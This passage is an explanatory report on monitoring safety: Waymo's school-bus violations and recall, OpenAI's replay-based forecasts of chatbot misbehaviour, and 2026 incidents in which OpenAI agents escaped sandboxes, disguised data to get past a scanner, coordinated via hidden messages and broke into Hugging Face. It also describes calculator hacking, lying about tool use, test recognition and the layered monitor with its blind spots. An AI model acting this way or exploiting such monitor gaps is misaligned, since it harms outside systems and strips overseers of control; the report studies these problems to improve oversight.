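This supports Waymo's main conclusion, but on older software and less than a fifth of the miles. It also isn't fully independent. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS used figures that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't provide theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing types of crash across all operators. Its results fit Waymo's pattern, but they can't show how often any operator crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the current system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

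According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman thinks aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The school bus failure is a good example because it never appeared in the crash figures.

### A broken rule and a disputed fix

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

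The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then continued. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company later identified it as the first known case of the fault. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

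NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet drove about two million miles a week. In Austin, the school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travelled to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it would recall the software. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend the service because it believed the fix was sufficient. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

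NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and how Waymo had first learned of each incident. Judging the fix requires the number of encounters, but Waymo has said publicly only that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If that means 5,000, the cars would have had about 35,000 encounters over the seven weeks in which the 12 citations occurred, or one citation for every 2,900 encounters. By the 3/n rule, less than two weeks without a violation would then have been good evidence that the fix had lowered the rate. Monitoring can detect a change in the rate of a common event much sooner than in that of a rare one, so rule violations are worth tracking even when the aim is to prevent deaths.

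But by late January 2026 Waymo had received at least four more violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. One had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A runtime monitor that relied on that answer would have found no violation.

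The recall addressed one software fault, but the law forbids passing a stopped school bus for any reason. There may also have been other causes before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, and the August release can't have caused any that happened before Waymo installed it.

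On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. This shows that the violations continued, but not that they became more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix lasted nearly a year and the fleet was driving more miles each week. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is weaker evidence than it sounds because those months include the summer holidays and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

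Human drivers are a low standard for comparison. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and Austin once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Waymo may well be right that its cars do better. Even so, each violation breaks the rule that no car passes a stopped bus, so whether the fix "held" depends partly on whether the promise in the safety case was a low rate of violations or none.

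### Counting the situations nobody has tested

Engineers use coverage-driven verification to look for such gaps before release. They developed it for computer chips, which had become too complicated for anyone to write every test by hand, and later applied it to driverless cars. They list the features of a situation that affect risk, such as the manoeuvre, the traffic and the weather. A program then generates large numbers of tests, and automatic checkers look for violations. The engineers track which combinations of features the tests have reached and treat every untested combination as remaining risk.

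For school buses the list might contain three directions of approach, four states of the bus's signals, two kinds of road, three patterns of surrounding traffic and three possibilities for the remote assistant: not consulted, right or wrong. That makes 216 combinations. If the tests of a release have covered 180 of them, 36 remain untested, even if the simulator has run millions of easy miles. The 3/n bound still applies within each combination, so 100 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate there is probably below 3 per cent.

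People still have to think of the features to list. If the list left out the remote assistant, it would give only 72 combinations, and a team could test all of them without simulating what happened on 12 January.

Yoav Hollander, one of the method's originators, proposed in 2026 to apply it to the alignment of frontier models. After a serious failure, developers would go back to the last version of the model saved before the problem began. They would try an improved way of training it, test the result under heavy pressure to misbehave, and repeat until the result was good enough. They would then continue training carefully and check periodically that their assumptions still held.

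In Hollander's main example, developers improve the model by training it on stories that show good behaviour in difficult situations. They use the list of features to decide which stories to write and which tests to run. For a model, the list might include the kind of request, who makes it and how the model should respond. If a model follows a harmful instruction from another AI agent, for example, developers would correct that case and could also add "request from another agent" to the list and test it in combination with everything else. Hollander acknowledges that laboratories already find failures, retrain and test again. He thinks the new part is working from an explicit list, so that one failure leads to many new tests and everyone can see what remains untested. His recommendation is informal and based on analogy, without experimental results.

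The analogy is weakest where the model can affect the test. Cars do not normally behave differently when they are tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did, because engineers had written software that recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. A language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share s of the tests, and otherwise misbehaves with probability r. The chance of seeing misbehaviour in one test is then (1 − s)r, so after n clean tests the bound becomes

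r ≈ 3 / ((1 − s)n)

If the model passes all 1,000 tests and recognises none of them, r is probably below 0.3 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the bound rises to 3 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on r, and adding more combinations to the list helps only if the new tests are harder to recognise.

Collisions and illegal passes are also easier for a checker to detect than deception, and a model's possible tasks vary far more than a car's. Hollander points out that nobody can just tell a frontier model to drive in San Francisco and expect it to manage, because the request leaves so much unspecified.

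He intends the method only for models that are already mostly aligned, and he wants developers to stop at the first sign of misalignment. He thinks defending against an advanced model that is already misaligned is more like computer security and extremely hard, because the model may cheat to achieve its own goals. Developers would therefore need some other reason to believe that a model is mostly aligned before they could rely on its test results, and a model that hides its misalignment would give them no sign to stop.

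## Forecasting a chat model's misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

A model that recognises tests can pass all of them and still misbehave in use. One remedy is to replace invented test prompts with ones people have already typed. OpenAI's version, deployment simulation, replays recorded conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. OpenAI then compares the forecast with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this on several versions of ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI, so they had access to conversations recorded before and after each release.

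### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
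4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the graders, which are fixed instructions for a model that labels replies. The share of replies a grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user spent several messages planning a trip and then asked the old model for today's exchange rate. The new model receives the same messages and writes its own answer. If it falsely claims to have looked up the rate, a grader flags the reply as a lie about tool use.

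The replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have said next, a weakness it shares with replayed driving scenes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts much.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. They tested the forecast for GPT-5.4 against the real rates in the roughly 700,000 conversations with that model. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

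The graders ran on GPT-5 and covered 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern honesty and effort. One of these, "fabricated facts", comes close to deception in the usual sense. The grader flags a reply that presents something as true although the model's chain of thought indicates that it isn't. In real use, GPT-5.4 did this in about one reply in 310. At that rate, nobody could claim that the model never deceives its users, but a forecast can still estimate whether the next model will do it more or less often.

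### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

These are nine of the 20 forecasts, as Williams and colleagues report them. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reasoning mentions being in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
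| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive, because the rate more than tripled from one model to the next and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. In the last two rows, the forecasts were lower than GPT-5.2's rates, but the actual rates roughly tripled.

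A developer deciding on a release may care most whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's results on this question with those from OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests. The tests use real prompts that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns in GPT-5.4's system card (the safety document published with a model) that error rates on them do not represent average use. The tests can still show which of two models does worse.

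The tests cover nine categories across three changes of model, which gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the older tests did so in 7.

That gap is partly due to one category. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored zero, so the tests predicted no direction of change. Without those three, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the tests 7 times. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the tests 9. The simulation is probably better at predicting large changes, but the evidence is limited, and nine of the 13 large changes come from earlier releases that the researchers analysed retrospectively.

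### The forecast that nothing changes

It takes less work to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one, and this method proved hard to beat.

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. But the paper's figures imply that using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts for GPT-5.4 would also have given a median error of about 1.5, and a worst error of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation. The forecasts also correlate strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but much of that could come from common behaviours staying common and rare ones staying rare.

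For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, meaning that they published the predictions and the statistical tests before looking at the results. They scored each forecast p against the observed rate q with

−(q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p))

where lower is better. Like the Brier score, this rule is proper. For calculator hacking, the simulation's 1.7 per 100,000 scores about 0.0039 and GPT-5.2's 11.0 scores about 0.0033.

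Averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation did slightly worse than assuming no change (p = 0.66). Common behaviours dominate this score. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. Its forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5, but this hardly affected the score. A developer who worries more about rare, serious behaviours than about common lies would need a different score.

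The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most for a release, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change that much.

The first forecasts, made before the release, were better than those from Challenging Prompts, but not significantly so (p = 0.13). After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which did much better (p = 0.006). They then found two mistakes in their analysis. The first was using a GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts of 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The second had weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts. Correcting the second raised the p-value to 0.047, and they say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory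 because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions. But only the first forecasts could have influenced the decision to release GPT-5.4, and those did not significantly beat either alternative. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions the failed comparison with the previous model's rates. The Decoder's article does report the 92 per cent success rate (12 out of 13), against 54 per cent for standard tests.

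### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. According to a passage from OpenAI's December 2025 account, reposted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug caused it by rewarding superficial use of the web tool.

This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. The automated audit found it when they replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, so the method would have revealed the problem before release. Replaying old conversations can therefore bring out a behaviour that the old model never showed, without anyone having to write a test for it.

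They later audited 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misalignment. They conclude that any such kind occurs in at most about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate they would expect 20 cases in the sample, and the chance of fewer than 10 is about 0.5 per cent. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least 10 times. The main evidence for this is that the audit caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

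Detecting calculator hacking was easier than forecasting its rate. To find out why the GPT-5.4 forecast was 21 times too low, the researchers used a third measurement, in which GPT-5.4 replied in the simulator to conversations from its own release. This splits the error in two:

forecast / real rate = (replay of new conversations / real rate) × (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations)

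The first factor measures how faithfully the simulator reproduces the live service, and the second measures how much users' conversations changed between releases. The two can offset each other, for example if the simulator halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

If the replay had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, imperfect replay must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this, but the published ChatGPT forecasts predate the fix.

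Developers can spot some of this error before release by replaying the old model too. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast in the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real 63.4. But the same correction would have worsened the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

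For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the model's standing instructions. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better. A forecast that is right in the second week after release may be wrong by the tenth, which is a reason to keep measuring.

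### Whether a model notices the replay

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this awareness from models made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common.

Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model each finished conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work. They report results for two groups of alignment tests (scheming and cheating on tasks) and four tests of ability.

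| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.84–29% |

Many of the tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations mistaken for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

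The 26.8 per cent comes almost entirely from one set of about 6,000 samples about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the reasoning mentioned a test 44 per cent of the time. In 8 of the other 14 sets on scheming, the reasoning never mentioned one. Yet the separate copy recognised nearly every sample in all of them as a test, so a model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it.

These figures are the strongest evidence for the method, but they come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. A capable model might notice that the style isn't its own, and this comparison doesn't test for that.

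Newer models may also be more alert to being tested. The AI publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned evaluation awareness much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its tests much less informative.

Replay also can't replace artificial tests for situations that rarely arise in ordinary chats. For example, finding out whether a model would sabotage a safety evaluation usually requires staging one. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a technique that might help in such tests by altering the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it were in real use. The researchers tried it on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests.

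### Replaying a coding agent's work

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would avoid this problem, but it could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the tools. Suppose the recorded agent was repairing a program. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the second model can return the recorded result. If the new agent runs a different command that needs no outside service, the second model can run it on a copy of the code from the time of the recording. For a network request, the second model can consult a read-only version of the service, and it can look up past tool calls to see what a typical response looks like. The recording becomes less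 useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to agents running GPT-5.4. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5 per cent with all the additional information, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The judge was also GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still detect differences.

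OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation then forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Comparing this forecast with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour would be a good test of the method for agents, but neither the paper nor the announcement reports what GPT-5.5 did afterwards.

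### Failures that a large sample misses

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a small chance of appearing in a sample of one million:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

So the simulation would miss it about nine times out of ten. By the 3/n rule, a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once would require about 30 million conversations, and the audit would still have to detect it. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests for rare dangers.

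Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for this. Suppose the failure happens only in conversations about a certain kind of medical device, which make up one in 1,000 of all conversations, and that it occurs in one in 10,000 of those. A million conversations from this group would contain about 100 failures, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would give the rate across all conversations. But this method requires guessing which group to sample, and a bad guess would leave the failure as hard to find as before.

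Replayed conversations are also less useful for testing new abilities. People wrote the old messages for the old model, so they asked for things they thought it could do. If a new model can manage a user's bank account, few of the recorded conversations will include a request to do so. Collecting more old conversations won't help, because users only start making these requests after the new model is released. The paper's method worked across four fairly similar models, which is weak evidence that it would work after a larger jump in ability.

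The forecast and the outcome also rely on the same graders. If a grader misses half of all lies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast could match the outcome perfectly while both were half the true rate. OpenAI had validated the graders separately, but several of them depend on the chain of thought revealing what the model intends, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

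### Whether outsiders can repeat it

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators collected these by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts of misbehaviour based on these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

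This result is surprisingly good given how old and short the conversations were. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and that 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting. Replaying them still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in real use. Forecasts were much worse for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools.

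Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. In the paper's analysis, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the graders worked without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect was larger for some categories, and in Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

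Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in artificial scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll point out that it could also mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

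No independent replication of the ChatGPT forecasts seems to have appeared by October 2026. Outsiders can make forecasts from WildChat but can't check them, because the real rates are in OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to compare public datasets with their private records and publish how well the two match. Outsiders would then know how far to trust such a dataset, though they would still have to take the company's word for the comparison. Letting an auditor run its own graders on a sample of the logs would be a stronger check, since it would also test the company's graders.

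## OpenAI's agents in 2026: what monitoring missed and what it later caught

Replaying chats one reply at a time reveals little about an agent that works on a single task for days. OpenAI learned about such agents largely from failures. In three episodes in 2026, agents got past restrictions the company had set, and each time OpenAI's records contained the evidence. The episodes differ in whether, and how quickly, anything checked those records.

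### A model that kept trying

The earliest episode involved a general-purpose model that OpenAI had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI was allowing limited internal use under monitoring. According to OpenAI's account of 20 July, the model was asked to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark behind the task tells participants to post their results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed that instruction instead. To do so, it had to get out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent's code runs. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out.

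OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and several later records built on its idea. This did no harm, but closing the post would have been too late if it had contained secret information.

In another task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. An automatic scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised what it was sending and tried again. It wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

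OpenAI credits the discovery of these problems to the limited, monitored release. It doesn't say whether a person or a program noticed them first, or how long that took. The company paused access to the model until it had built new tests and safeguards.

### Judging a sequence of actions

The scanner failed because it checked each action separately. The payment gate has a similar weakness when an agent splits a payment, and its operators can fix that only because someone thought of it. Nobody can list every way a persistent agent might reach a forbidden result through permitted steps.

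Trajectory-level monitoring judges the whole sequence of an agent's actions and asks what result they are working towards. To see what this adds, suppose that one session in 10,000 involves an attempt to get round a restriction. Suppose also that each step in such a session is only twice as likely to occur there as in honest work. After one step, the chance of misconduct is about 1 in 5,000, and no sensible monitor would interrupt. After 20 steps, the odds are

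(1 / 9,999) × 2²⁰ ≈ 105 to 1

or a probability of about 99 per cent. The calculation treats each step as independent evidence, which real steps are not, so it exaggerates the gain. But weak signs can still add up to a strong case when a monitor considers them together.

OpenAI's monitor reviewed each session as it progressed, looking for signs that the model was bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It could pause the session and alert the user, who then decided whether the model should continue. The monitor lacks the certainty of the payment gate because it has to judge whether a sequence of actions is "working towards" something forbidden, and it may do so only after the harmful step.

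To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems too low for some cases. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments.

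After this test, OpenAI restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### The July intrusion

On the same day that OpenAI published this account, its investigators worked out that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, under reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from IM1, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

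| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team sees some of this and some of the messages |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity takes the service down, and security staff open an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again |
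| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual use of credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face credited its own AI with an important part in detecting and investigating it, although the company didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in and 68 days after the first message between agents. The alert came from ordinary security monitoring, which detected odd behaviour by an account, not from a monitor of the agents themselves. By then the agents had also compromised four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says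 it paused AI training for two weeks*).

The agents had discussed what they were doing in their chains of thought, sometimes with misgivings. One agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", and a few refused to take part. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It ran them on many of its frontier training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, which it considered its riskiest work. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

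Some people at OpenAI had also seen part of the problem in May, but those who dealt with the July outage didn't know how much that mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, closed the routes they knew about and let the evaluations resume. Rebuilding the service happened to delete the agents' messages, but the agents soon found another way to communicate. A monitor would have helped little if the people who received its alerts hadn't passed them on, so OpenAI has also written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

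Two of the investigation's findings also matter for testing. First, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Second, most of these agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but in their reasoning they assumed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the days they spent attacking outside systems did not improve their scores. Williams and colleagues looked for this kind of metagaming in chats, but here the consequences were far worse.

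OpenAI also measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during the test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ordinary ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. A safety test of the finished product could therefore have given a reassuring result that did not apply to the same model inside the laboratory.

### The rebuilt monitor, layer by layer

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) outlines the new monitor, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides it into four layers. NDTV Profit describes what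 each layer does.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the numbers a model computes internally, as it produces each token, for worrying patterns. They use little enough compute to run all the time, and OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) provides outside evidence that such signals exist. It reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to gain a reward, and probes that detect it in real time.

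A probe may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody trained it to recognise. OpenAI therefore sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes let through to the next layer anyway. If the probes miss some new behaviour completely, the chance that the sample includes it at least once in n occurrences is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that the sample includes at least one occurrence of a problem reaches 50 per cent after 14 occurrences and 95 per cent after 59. The sample is good for finding common problems, but it would probably miss a serious one that happened only once.

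Layer 1 is a reviewing model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding agents skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer. It checks them at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent can do a lot in one turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

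Layer 2 is an investigating agent. While the reviewer sees recent activity, the investigator can read the whole session history, find out what an evaluation was for, and run code in isolation to examine evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security, which looks for incidents that somebody must stop, and another for alignment, which looks for behaviour that researchers should study.

Layer 3 applies to sensitive work. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other telemetry and records of past incidents, so it depends less on what the agent writes about itself. The cameras on Austin's school buses similarly provided evidence that a car's own log might lack. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person.

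The monitoring has so many layers because serious breaches are rare. Suppose 10 sessions in a million contain a serious breach, and each of three layers passes on for further review 95 per cent of the breaches and 2 per cent of the harmless sessions it receives.

| Stage | Breaches remaining | Harmless sessions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the probes | 9.5 | 20,000 |
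| After the reviewer | 9.0 | 400 |
| After the investigator | 8.6 | 8 |

The probes alone would produce more alerts than the security team could handle, while three layers produce about 17, half of them genuine. But every layer discards some real breaches, and more would get through if the layers shared blind spots. These rates are invented because OpenAI doesn't publish its own, as Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) points out. OpenAI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other versions of GPT-5.6, though it had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol.

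In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as running it, although the figure varies a lot from one kind of work to another.

In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. By late October, according to NDTV Profit, the most urgent alerts typically reached security and training staff within 15 minutes. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Some critical alerts already trigger a pause automatically.

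These times apply only where alerts are switched on. Diario TI reports that false alarms are too frequent for OpenAI to page staff at all hours about every kind of work. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at night. Most others are sent during working hours, and paging was turned off for internal coding agents. The monitoring covers much more, including every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would stop the work automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

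Customers get a more limited version of this monitoring. It covers some outside use of the most capable models with tools and can pause a conversation, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the system "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity" and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Under that advice, a company whose agent pays invoices would still have a person approve payments.

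METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, tested the system as it stood before this expansion and found gaps in monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them, except for one repair that was still under way on 29 October.

### The September training run

In September a model in a training run exploited a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate, and contacted an outside chatbot. This time a monitor was running, and it flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

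OpenAI stopped frontier reinforcement learning for the second time in three months. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

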